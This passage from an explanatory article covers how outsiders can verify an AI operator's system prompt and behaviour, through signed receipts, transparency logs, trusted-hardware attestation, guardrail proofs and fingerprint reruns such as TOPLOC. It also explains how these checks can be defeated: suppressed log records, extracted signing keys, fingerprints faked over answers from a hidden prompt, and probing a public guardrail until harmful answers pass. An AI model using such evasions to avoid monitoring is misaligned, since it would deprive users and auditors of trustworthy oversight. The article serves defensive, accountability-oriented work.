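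In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the overhead of closing this gap. The paper's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks each request against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. In buffered mode, it returns the receipt at once, marked as not durable. In the two synchronised modes, it first waits for the operating system to confirm that the record is on disk.

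On one Apple computer with four parallel workers, buffered mode handled 27,193 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. The synchronised modes handled about 242 a second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Adding workers didn't help, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Each write took about 4 milliseconds, so each request took about 16 milliseconds with four workers and about 32 with eight.

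An airline that answers 50 questions a minute could easily wait for each record to be written to disk. A service with thousands of requests a second would have to split its log or accept that a crash may erase the latest records. The measurements cover a single component on a single machine. Beshane built this version after the performance claims in an earlier paper could not be reproduced with the released prototype.

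### A signed receipt, field by field

The records described so far stay with the operator or in its ledger. A receipt is a signed record that the operator can give to someone else. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a receipt format with twelve required fields.

| Field | Content | What a verifier should know |
|---|---|---|
| v | Version of the format, currently 1 | Also determines the signature method |
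| attestation_id | Unique number of the receipt | Lets two parties refer to the same receipt |
| trace_id | The issuer's own number for the model call | Useful only with access to the issuer's logs |
| org_id | Organisation for which the issuer made the decision | The issuer fills this in |
| request_hash | SHA-256 hash of the request | Covers the request as the issuer received it |
| model | Name of the model | Does not prove that this model ran |
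| outcome | Whether the request was allowed, blocked or stopped as part of a runaway loop | Concerns the request, not the answer |
| policy_applied | Names of the rules applied | Does not prove that the rules were suitable |
| cost_prevented_eur | The issuer's estimate of money saved | Proves nothing; new issuers should enter 0 |
| timestamp | Date and time | The issuer chooses it |
| public_key | Key for checking the signature | The verifier must already know it from another source |
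| signature | Signature over all the other fields | Shows that nobody has changed them since |

Optional fields can link a receipt to an earlier one, as in a hash chain. Chueayen notes that this doesn't stop an issuer from leaving a decision out of the chain.

The request that request_hash covers depends on who issues the receipt. If the airline's website issues it, the hash covers what the passenger's browser sent, which includes her question but not the system prompt. If a gateway between the airline and its supplier issues it, the hash covers the rendered prompt that the airline's software sent, including the airline's instructions. Two valid receipts for the same answer can therefore contain different hashes.

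Neither receipt would let the passenger prove which answer she got, because the format has no field for the answer. It also has no fields for the manifest's hash or tool results, and the airline can't add them because verifiers must reject receipts with unknown fields. The Attested Inference Receipt, described in another draft that Chueayen points to, is closer to what the passenger needs. It combines the model's identity and the hashes of the input and output with evidence from a TEE.

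Chueayen's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet standards body, and not a standard. It is dated 8 August 2026 and expires on 9 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. According to the abstract of the 25 July version, a verifier could confirm "what was decided". The 8 August version changed this to what the issuer's signing key "attested was decided". The newer wording is more accurate, and it reflects the main objection to receipts, which is that a signature shows only what the issuer attested, not whether it is true.

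### When the signer is the party in question

None of these protections stops the airline from logging a false prompt or skipping the record. A false record still fits into the hash chain, the witnesses sign the new root, and the passenger's receipt passes every check. A skipped record leaves no gap in the log, so Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals. Beshane likewise warns that the holder of the signing key can suppress records before the program seals them into a signed batch.

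Publishing the roots outside the company commits it to the contents of its records early. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a root for every 100 records on a low-cost blockchain costs $2.30 per 100,000 records. At 50 answers a minute, the airline would publish a root every two minutes, so it would have to falsify a record before it knew which passengers would complain. That would require software that falsified records routinely, which an employee or a court could find.

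Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is the only option that doesn't require the two sides to agree in advance on whom to trust. Their comparison with transparency logs and timestamping services is only theoretical, and they accept that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if the parties can agree on an auditor. A transparency log seems the better fit for an airline and its regulator.

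Copies held by customers protect against later deletion. If every passenger affected by the earlier four-minute edit had received a receipt, the airline couldn't safely delete those 200 records. Should each passenger have a 1% chance of checking that her record is still in the log, the chance that at least one of them finds it missing is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

This protection depends on the airline issuing the receipts, because a passenger who never got one has nothing to compare with the log.

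*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the service that receives an agent's request signs the receipt, instead of the agent's operator. For example, an airline's payment company could sign a receipt for each refund the airline's assistant issued, and the airline could not forge it. The receipts would show what the assistant did but not its instructions. The scheme fails if the service colludes with the operator, though faking a record of an action that involved several services would require false receipts from all of them. If the log is empty, the agent may have done nothing or may have used only services that don't issue receipts.

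The remaining option is to use a TEE to run the program that assembles the prompt, sends it and signs the record. Only this program could use the signing key, so the airline's staff could no longer write a false record by hand. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for the program that passes on an agent's tool calls, but they haven't built it. The verifier would have to trust the hardware and know what the program does, including whether any text can reach the model without passing through the program.

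### What EU law requires operators to log

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention prompts. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. As appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes, the Act doesn't specify which data other systems should record. The Act also doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, so a plain log could comply.

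Some operators may still have to log their prompts. The Act defines a substantial modification as an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A new system prompt could do either, and an operator that didn't record its prompts would struggle to identify the change from its logs. This is an inference from the text, and regulators may read it differently.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields where these systems are used. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the duty applies from 2 August 2028. The airline's refund assistant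 probably falls into neither group.

### The privacy cost of keeping full prompts

A log of full prompts contains passengers' names, their bookings and whatever they typed, perhaps including the illness that made them cancel. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of it. Limiting who can read the log reduces this risk but slows investigations, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its privacy rules kept engineers from seeing the conversations that had gone wrong.

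Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore log only hashes and basic data such as the time and the tool's name, and store the full records elsewhere in encrypted form. Each record has its own key, so the airline can open three records for an auditor without revealing the other 97 in the batch. But the software derives all these keys from one batch key, so a court that obtains the batch key can read everything in the batch. Deleting one passenger's key doesn't erase her data, because the airline can derive the key again. To erase the data, it has to destroy or re-encrypt the batch key material. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this would satisfy EU data protection law.

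Someone who knows the template and the passenger's flight could guess her question from the hash, just as they could guess the state of the flag. Chueayen recommends treating the request hash as potentially personal data and suggests hashing with a secret key where necessary, but outsiders can't check a keyed hash by themselves. With a commitment to each record, the passenger could check her own record if the airline gave her the random number used in its commitment.

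The airline could also store less. A 10,000-word prompt takes up about 60 kilobytes, so a million full records a month would need about 60 gigabytes, nearly all of it copies of the same template. The airline could instead store the template once and, for each request, only the inserted values and the hash of the finished prompt. An auditor could refill the template, hash the result and compare it with the logged hash. If another program had added "later" to the prompt, the auditor would get 438 where the log has 574. She would know that the model received a different prompt, but nobody could tell her what it said.

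## Trusted hardware that reports which prompt and configuration were loaded

If the airline uses a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) to assemble its prompts and sign its records, its staff can't read the program's memory or change its code while it runs. The airline still chooses which program to run. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes TEEs for the software that passes requests between applications and language models. According to the paper, the protection holds even against the server's operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several customers.

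Isolation doesn't show a user which program is running, so the processor also hashes the software it loads and signs a statement of the result. The hash is called the measurement, and checking the signed statement from a distance is called remote attestation.

### From start-up to a signed report

Suppose the airline puts its gateway in a TEE. The gateway fills in the template and sends the finished prompt to the model's supplier. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it. The processor hashes the firmware, the firmware hashes the operating system, and the operating system hashes the gateway. Edgeless Systems, which sells software for TEEs, extends this chain to the main file system. The machine mounts it read-only so that the measured files don't change.

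The hardware has too little storage for a long list of hashes. As Red Hat explains, the list stays in ordinary memory, with a readable description of each entry, and the device keeps only hashes that can confirm it. Each time the machine loads something, the device updates its stored value:

new = H(old ‖ H(event))

H is the hash function, "event" is the item loaded, and ‖ joins two values end to end. In the toy version, joining means multiplying the old value by 31 and adding the new hash. Let the words "firmware", "system" and "gateway", with hashes 003, 311 and 452, stand for the first three items:

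- firmware: 0 × 31 + 3 = 3
- operating system: 3 × 31 + 311 = 404
- gateway: 404 × 31 + 452 = 12,976, which leaves 976
- prompt, "You may refund": 976 × 31 + 438 = 30,694, which leaves 694

If the prompt contains "must", the final value is 968. Loading the approved text afterwards doesn't hide the mistake, because the last three digits of 968 × 31 + 438 are 446. Software can add events to the value but can't set it directly, so in practice the only way back to 694 is a restart.

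To check the gateway, the verifier sends it a nonce, a random number she has never used before. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together. Without the nonce, the airline could save Monday's report, load "must" on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the report also identifies the processor model, firmware version and individual chip.

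The verifier then checks who signed the report. The manufacturer certifies the keys of its chips, and she follows the certificates from the key that signed the report up to the manufacturer's own. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that, depending on the technology, either dedicated hardware or a software-based module signs the report. If a software module signed it, the verifier also needs evidence about the module. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, which documents the AI company's encrypted model service, describes one solution for AMD processors. The hardware's report covers the firmware that runs the module and is tied to the module's keys, and those keys sign the later measurements.

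Finally, the verifier compares the measurement with her reference value. If she expects 694 and the report contains 968, she sends nothing. But she can't determine from the report whether 694 was the right value to expect.

### Making sure the question reaches the attested program

A server could pass all these checks without ever answering a passenger. Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Trust, but Verify*, which looks for ways to police a network of volunteers who run language models on their own computers. They argued that even if a TEE proves it holds a particular model, nobody can verify that the server uses that model to answer requests from the internet. The airline could use one machine with the approved prompt to produce reports and send every passenger's question to an ordinary machine.

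Key binding addresses most of this objection. After the gateway starts, it generates a key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private key there. It puts the public key, or its hash, in a field of the attestation report, and the hardware signs that field along with the measurement. The verifier checks the report and then encrypts her question with the public key. If the airline forwards the encrypted question to the ordinary machine, that machine can't read it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes the same binding for encrypted web connections, where it ties the report to the connection in use.

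The attested program's code determines what happens to the question after decryption. A gateway could pass the question to an unprotected supplier, or choose between two prompts according to the passenger's country. Either would be visible in the source code, but the report would still be valid. The objection therefore still applies to the airline's supplier unless the supplier also runs its model in a TEE and the gateway checks the supplier's report before sending the prompt.

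The check also has to run somewhere the operator doesn't control. The passenger's browser loads its code from the airline's website, so a dishonest airline could send her a page that displays a tick without checking anything. Cohere's customers instead run a small program themselves, which refuses to send data if any check fails. Cohere also shows a green shield in its web app, but warns that the shield is only informational because nothing ties it to the customer's connection.

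On Intel processors, Intel's attestation service exchanges a nonce with the machine on behalf of Cohere's customer. The service then issues a token that is valid for a few minutes, and the customer's program checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired. This saves the customer work but requires them to trust Intel's service too. Customers who want more assurance can ask Intel for cryptographic proof that the service itself ran unmodified code in TEEs.

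### How GPUs join the protected environment

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, so protecting only the main processor would leave the prompt exposed on its way to the model. According to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, newer accelerators support an encrypted link that ends inside the protected virtual machine, so the host's operating system cannot read or alter the data sent over it.

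Before using the link, the virtual machine has to check the GPU. In Edgeless Systems' documented procedure, the virtual machine resets the GPU and requests signed evidence from it. Programs can use the GPU only after NVIDIA's attestation service checks that evidence. Cohere checks, among other things, that the GPU is a genuine model with the necessary protection, that its debug mode is off, and that its firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values.

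A GPU's attestation report covers the chip and its firmware. The weights and the prompt arrive later from the main processor, so a valid GPU report would be the same whether the prompt used "may" or "must". Software on the main processor has to measure the weights and the prompt.

In April 2025, Yuan and colleagues considered the hardware too scarce and noted that the H100 was the first NVIDIA GPU with TEE support. The choice was wider by mid-2026, when Google was offering a preview of protected virtual machines with less expensive NVIDIA GPUs, according to InfoQ (2026).

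### Three ways to cover the prompt

An operator can put the prompt file in the measured image, the package of software that the TEE starts from. Changing "may" to "must" in the prompt then changes the measurement, just as changing the gateway's code would. But every edit requires a new image, a restart and a new reference value. The operator also has to make sure that the file is in the image. ANSSI notes that a TEE can start with a minimal program that fetches more code from encrypted storage. If the airline's image contained only such a loader, its start measurement would be the same whichever prompt the loader fetched.

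A second approach is to keep the prompt outside the image and have the gateway add the file's hash to the measurement each time it loads the file. This would catch the four-minute edit that the drift checks at 12:00 and 12:10 missed. Suppose the gateway has loaded the approved prompt, which says "may", and its measurement is 694. For each later load, it multiplies the measurement by 31, adds the file's hash, and keeps the last three digits. At 12:03 someone loads a version that says "must", with hash 712, and 694 × 31 + 712 gives 226. At 12:07 the gateway reloads the approved version, with hash 438, and 226 × 31 + 438 gives 444. A report at 12:10 therefore contains 444 instead of 694, even though the approved prompt is back in place.

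The drawback is that the verifier can no longer compare the measurement with one fixed number. She needs the event log to see which loads produced 444, and a rule for deciding which loads are acceptable. Edgeless Systems describes a similar problem with Linux's run-time measurements, which vary between runs and need a program to evaluate the log. The log also has to be linked to individual answers, since 444 doesn't show whether a particular passenger asked her question at 12:02 or 12:05.

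In the third approach, the measured gateway hashes each rendered prompt and signs that hash together with the hash of the answer. Only this approach covers the flag and refund period used for a particular passenger.

| Change to the refund assistant | Prompt in the measured image | Prompt measured when loaded | Signed hash of each rendered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May" becomes "must" in the template | New measurement | New measurement | New hash |
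| An employee turns on VOUCHER_FIRST in the flag service | Missed | Missed unless the gateway also measures flags | New hash |
| The fare table returns 3 days instead of 30 | Missed | Missed | New hash, but the verifier has to know that 3 is wrong |
| The supplier adds a sentence after the prompt leaves the gateway | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A new hash is useful only to someone who can work out what the hash should have been. Suppose the airline publishes its template and the gateway hashes the instructions separately from the conversation. The refund period can take 47 values, from 14 to 60 days, and the flag has two states, so there are 94 possible texts. The passenger's software can hash all 94 and look for a match, from which she would learn the refund period and whether her prompt included the voucher sentence. With ten flags there would be 48,128 texts, still few enough for a computer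 to check easily.

If none of them matches, the gateway used a text that the published template can't produce. But such a list would be impossible if even one variable, like SERVICE_NOTICE, accepted free text. The passenger would then need to see the inserted text.

As with an ordinary log, the gateway must hash the prompt after the last insertion. Attestation will also succeed for a program that hashes too early, so a verifier can rule out this error only by reading the gateway's code.

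### An evaluation record for grant applications

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, combines the first and third approaches in a design for public funding agencies. If applicants could read the scoring rubric, they could write for the model instead of improving their research. But a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the rubric it had adopted. The design produces a signed record for each application, called an attested evaluation bundle:

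1. The agency's software hashes the submitted file, strips out hidden text and metadata, and hashes the cleaned version. It keeps a report of anything suspicious that it found.
2. A TEE starts and measures the software, the model weights or a verifiable pointer to them, the rubric, the prompt template and the security settings.
3. An independent verifier compares the measurement with a reference manifest. The agency signed this manifest when it adopted the policy and placed it in a transparency log.
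4. Inside the TEE, the software joins the system prompt, the rubric and the cleaned application, and hashes the complete input. It then runs the model and hashes the output.
5. A key generated inside the TEE for this session signs all four hashes, the measurement, the attestation report, the output and a timestamp from an outside authority.

The bundle lets an applicant check that the agency evaluated the file she sent and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. It doesn't show her the rubric, but if she and another applicant find the same measurement in their bundles, they know the same rubric was loaded for both. An auditor with permission to read the rubric and the prompt could also rebuild the complete input and compare its hash with the one in the bundle.

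The first step is a weak point because it happens outside the TEE. If the cleaning software dropped a page, the TEE would evaluate an incomplete application. Bicakci relies on the auditor to check that the cleaning followed the agency's policy, which the auditor can do as long as the same file always produces the same cleaned version. The agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the manifest that defines a correct evaluation, so Bicakci would prefer that a regulator or another independent body maintain it.

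The paper describes a design but reports no tests of it. Bicakci says agencies should measure the overhead in their own systems before assuming it is negligible. He also limits his claim to the process, since a badly designed rubric applied the same way to everyone would still produce valid bundles.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A company can keep its prompt secret and still prove that a public guardrail ran when its system produced an answer. A guardrail is a program that checks a model's inputs, answers or tool calls and can block them. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that produces such proofs and described it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

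The guardrail and the code around it are open source, and the TEE measures both at the start. The developer then loads the private agent, including its system prompt, without the TEE measuring any of it. The surrounding code passes the user's message to the agent and applies the guardrail. It then requests a hardware-signed report containing the measurement and a hash of the message and the answer. Users can compute the expected measurement from the public code.

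The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon TEE. Verification failed in all 10 trials in which they changed a line of the guardrail's code, all 100 in which they altered a byte of the report, and all 100 in which they altered the answer. These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures were set up correctly, but they don't measure how well the system would resist someone looking for a flaw in the code.

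In one experiment, generating an answer took 2.83 seconds in the TEE and 2.05 seconds outside it, and the safety check took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42. Creating the report added a tenth of a second. In total, users waited about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Jin and colleagues put the average overhead at 34%, but the four increases in their results range from 25% to 38% and average 30%. The times varied widely between answers. Checking a report took 5 milliseconds.

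The server cost rose much more, from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents ($7.49 to $138.24 over a 30-day month), because the TEE had to hold the whole system in memory. That increase would matter to a hobbyist who runs a free bot, but hardly to an airline. The model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, so these figures don't include the cost of running a large model in a TEE.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such a proof as proof of safety. The safety filter they used caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also keep testing against it until harmful answers get through. Their example is a financial news agent that shows users a valid proof while giving them false advice. A flaw in the measured code might also let the agent bypass the guardrail, for instance by running commands inside the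 TEE. To reduce that risk, they suggest letting developers load only prompts and other text that can't run as a program.

The airline could use the same method to keep its prompt secret while publishing a guardrail that rejects an answer to a refund question if the answer mentions a voucher before cash. The passenger would learn nothing about VOUCHER_FIRST, but she would have evidence that the guardrail had checked her answer. That may be more useful to her than the prompt's hash, provided the guardrail recognises vouchers reliably.

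### What commercial services attest

Companies have built most commercial services of this kind to keep users' data private. They need to show that the software on their servers can't store or leak a conversation, which they can do without identifying the system prompt.

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for requests that need a larger model than an Apple device can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. The attestation includes all code on the server, and the model files have the same integrity protection as the code. But the device builds the request, which contains the prompt, the choice of model and the settings. The server's measurement would therefore cover instructions stored in its software, but not instructions that the device adds to the user's words.

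In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run some of these requests in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company keeps full control of the software and that its devices will trust only software it has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the software that runs beneath the protected virtual machines. These measures do not identify which system prompt was loaded.

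Cohere's list of measurements is the most detailed. It covers the firmware, the operating system, the start-up settings and a policy that allows only approved programs to run. On Intel processors, one register also records run-time measurements, and Cohere gives "the inference stack and configuration" as the example. A prompt would fit well in that register, but Cohere doesn't list one. The omission matters less to a business customer that writes its own prompt. If the airline sent its requests to a Cohere vault, it would already know what they contained and would mainly need evidence that the measured software added nothing to them.

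Google's equivalent for consumers, Private AI Compute, gave outsiders less to check at its launch. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google compares its servers' measurements with internal reference values and gives a secret key to the servers that pass. The user's device then checks that the server has this key, so the user relies on Google's own check of the measurements. Google also publishes hashes of the server programs before they handle any traffic. As of November 2025, it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. The document doesn't mention system prompts.

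Microsoft's confidential inferencing service may go furthest. Bicakci writes that it has a publicly verifiable policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Such a policy would directly address which prompt was loaded, but his description relies on a 2024 Microsoft article, which is weak evidence of what customers can check in late 2026. He also cites a 2025 Anthropic report on confidential inference, but it describes a design for keeping prompts and outputs private and doesn't establish that Claude's users can verify its instructions. It is also unclear whether users of OpenAI's and Meta's chatbots can check the system prompt through hardware.

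### Where an outsider gets the reference value

If the airline tells the passenger to expect 694 and its server then reports 694, she has learned only that the airline is consistent. She still needs a way to connect the number to software that someone has examined. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a government that forces a cloud company to install a compromised version. The hash of that version would match the company's reference value, so the match would give customers no assurance.

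With a reproducible build, anyone who builds the program from the published source gets an identical file and therefore the same hash, so outsiders can calculate the value themselves. Ordinary builds often produce different files for trivial reasons, such as writing the date into the finished file. In the toy version, "gateway" always gives 452. If the build program appends the day, "gateway monday" gives 564 and "gateway friday" gives 115, although the source hasn't changed. An outsider who built the program on Friday couldn't tell whether Monday's official version contained a hidden addition. Signed build provenance would show her which source the build service claims to have used, but she would have to trust that service.

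A company that doesn't want to publish its source code can publish the compiled programs and record their measurements in a transparency log. Apple does this, and also publishes the source code of some security-critical parts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the programs and run them on a Mac. The log protects against a server running a special version for one user, because that user's device would refuse a server whose measurement wasn't in the log.

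A device can trust a program as soon as it is in the log, but Apple promises to publish the program only within 90 days of that entry, or once the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Researchers may therefore still see a program only after it has handled users' data. A log entry also doesn't prove that anyone has read the program, as Trusted Computing Group points out, though it does prevent an operator from quietly installing a bad version and later denying it.

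Cohere publishes the rules that its customers' software applies. For AMD processors, each release of the rules lists the approved measurements and has a signature in a public log. A customer can check that the rules in use match the published ones, and can measure the operating system image and its settings independently.

If the prompt is secret, the airline could publish a commitment to each approved text instead of the text itself, and a trusted auditor could read the text and sign a statement about its contents. The passenger would then accept a report only if the prompt's commitment had an auditor's statement. She would have to trust the auditor's account of the prompt, but she wouldn't have to trust the airline to keep using it. The public could also see how often the airline changed its prompt, without seeing the text.

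### Attacks by someone who has the machine

Attestation depends on a signing key that the machine's owner can't extract. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection on some Intel and AMD processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory connection. In some of the attacks, they obtained keys used to sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to resist such physical attacks.

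This is a reasonable answer for a company protecting its data from remote intruders, but the party the passenger suspects may own the server. With an extracted key, the airline could run "must" and sign a report containing 694 and the passenger's fresh nonce. It could also bind the report to any encryption key it chose. The certificates would be genuine, so she could not detect the forgery unless the manufacturer had learned of the theft and withdrawn the key.

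An airline that rents its servers would need the cloud company's help to mount such an attack. The Trusted Computing Group considers this separation valuable when the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company are also different firms. Cloud companies increasingly design their own chips, so the two are more often the same firm. In the guardrail experiment, Amazon supplied the server, measured the code and certified the report, and Jin and colleagues explicitly assume that it did all three correctly.

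Apple's design takes physical attackers into account. Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor further checks when the servers arrive. Each request is encrypted for only a few servers, which are selected by a system without access to the user's identity. An attacker who took over one machine could therefore read a small share of requests but couldn't choose whose. For the servers in Google's data centres, Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of all the hardware. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires evidence that traces back to at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key would not be enough to forge it.

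Some attacks don't require physical access. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a malicious host can infer or influence what happens in a TEE through subtle leaks, such as timing. Bicakci says that processor updates only partly prevent this. A leaked prompt would reveal the airline's secret without weakening the passenger's evidence. But if the gateway's signing key leaked, the airline could forge the records the TEE was supposed to protect.

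### What a valid report leaves open

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors in the intended software. This is true even if the hardware is perfect. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning was in code that Anthropic had released deliberately, so that code would have passed attestation.

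The commercial director's voucher sentence would also pass, because the airline would add the new measurement to its list of approved values. A passenger who could read the published wording would at least know about the sentence. If the wording were secret, she would depend on the auditor to object, and an auditor asked only to confirm that the text matched its commitment would have no reason to.

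The fare table is outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), so the gateway signs whatever number the table returns, even if it is wrong. The passenger can later prove that the assistant's instructions gave her three days to apply for a refund, but she would need the fare database's records to find out who entered that number.

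## Rerunning the computation or proving it cryptographically

If the airline's supplier adds a sentence to the prompt after it leaves the gateway, the gateway's measurements and signatures stay the same, but the numbers the model computes change. A verifier with her own copy of the model can run the prompt she expects and compare her numbers with the supplier's. If the supplier won't share the model or the prompt, it can give her a cryptographic proof that a committed model and prompt produced the answer. Rerunning takes little computation but requires access to the model and prompt, which an operator might want to hide. A proof doesn't require that access, but in a recent test, producing one took about a hundred times as long as producing the answer it covered.

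### Why an exact comparison fails

Sending the same prompt to the same model again and comparing the answers is an unreliable check, because the answers can differ even when both machines run the declared model and settings. Models usually pick words partly at random, and their arithmetic also depends on the hardware. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the last 0.4 gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software version and how many chips share the work.

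A hash of the model's internal numbers would therefore differ between two honest providers. Verde avoids this by forcing every machine to calculate in the same order, which Song reports slows a single GPU by 58% to 98% in 32-bit arithmetic. Most methods instead accept small differences and flag large ones.

### How TOPLOC compares two runs

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe such a check. It works as follows:

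1. While the model writes an answer, the provider's software reads the last hidden layer, a list of numbers from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next word. The smallest model in the tests, Llama 3.1 8B, has 4,096 of these numbers for each token.
2. Every 32 tokens, the software keeps the 128 numbers furthest from zero, with their positions in the list. It also keeps one such set for the prompt.
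3. It encodes each set as a polynomial and passes the result on as a fingerprint.
4. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into her own copy of the model. Because she already has every word, she can process them all in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one at a time.
5. She finds her own 128 largest numbers, uses the polynomial to recover the provider's number for each of those positions, and compares the two.

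A toy version shows how a polynomial can store the positions for free. Suppose the software keeps only two numbers, 9 at position 3 and 4 at position 6, and works with remainders after division by 11. The line 2x + 3 passes through both points:

- position 3: 2 × 3 + 3 = 9
- position 6: 2 × 6 + 3 = 15, which leaves 4

The fingerprint is the pair 2 and 3. If the verifier's largest numbers are also at positions 3 and 6, she gets back 9 and 4. If a different prompt puts her largest numbers at positions 3 and 5, the line gives 2 for position 5, which would match her own number only by luck.

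With 128 numbers, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. Two more bytes for the divisor bring the fingerprint to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the complete layer. A 512-token answer needs 16 fingerprints, plus one for the prompt, for a total of 4,386 bytes.

The software keeps the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. Computers store such numbers in two parts, an exponent for the size and a mantissa for the digits, much like 4.38 × 10². In one experiment with 2,000 questions, the exponents of the 128 largest numbers matched exactly in 99.5% of cases, compared with 91.5% across the whole layer. The verifier rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the rest are too far apart.

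### What the tests detected

Ong and colleagues ran three open models on two types of GPU and with several versions of the software. The worst honest run had 28 mismatched exponents, ten below the limit. The researchers then added system prompts that the verifier didn't have. One told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, another to avoid opinions about homelessness and poverty, and a third to praise tacos in every answer. Every altered run had at least 67 mismatches.

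When the researchers substituted a different model, at least 125 of the 128 exponents differed. The check also caught a provider that claimed 32-bit precision but used a 16-bit format. The average mantissa difference was at least 27,892, against a limit of 256. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit formats was small, and Ong and colleagues warn that the check may reliably distinguish them only when both sides use the same hardware setup and software.

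The method made no errors in the main tests. But the researchers chose the limits after analysing error figures from the same experiments, so this is weaker evidence than a perfect score on new data. Creating the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking them took 81 milliseconds.

To use the method, the verifier needs the model's weights and the full prompt. An airline that rents an open model has both, because it can download the weights and it wrote the prompt. It could rerun a few hundred answers a day to see whether its supplier had added anything. The passenger has neither, so she would have to rely on an auditor with access to both.

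The voucher sentence resembles the vitamin advertisement, so a rerun would probably detect it if the supplier had fingerprinted the run that produced the answer. A rerun might not detect a change from "may" to "must". Ong and colleagues say that minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect, and their tests don't include any one-word edits.

### When the answer comes from a different prompt

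A provider can also defeat the check by writing the answer with a small, cheap model and then running the claimed model over the finished text to produce the fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The same trick should work with prompts. The supplier could generate the answer with the voucher sentence in the prompt, then run the model over that answer under the prompt that the airline sent. The fingerprints would match the airline's rerun because both come from the same model, prompt and text. The extra pass takes little time, for the same reason that checking is fast.

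A matching fingerprint shows that someone ran the claimed model and prompt over this answer, but not that the prompt produced it.

To close the gap, the verifier also has to check how the software picked each word. In the earlier example, the model begins with "refund" 80% of the time under the published prompt and 30% of the time with the voucher sentence. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "refund" if the number is below that probability. If the verifier knows the number was 0.55, she expects "refund", but the voucher prompt gives "voucher". The two prompts lead to different words whenever the number falls between 0.30 and 0.80, so this one choice exposes the hidden sentence half the time.

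Both sides can generate the same random numbers if they share a starting value, called a seed. *DiFR* uses either shared seeds or a compressed form of the model's internal numbers. According to Song, it can tell a model compressed to 4 bits from the original with a score (AUC) above 0.999, meaning that when an altered sample is compared with an honest one, the altered one looks more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. That result is for a changed model rather than a changed prompt. The verifier needs the seed as well as the weights and the full prompt.

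### Checking a few layers instead of rerunning everything

In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) tested TOPLOC against attacks designed to change the answer while leaving the largest numbers in the last layer almost unchanged. TOPLOC's overall detection rate fell to 82.59%, compared with 96.02% for their method. The largest improvement was on tampered prompts.

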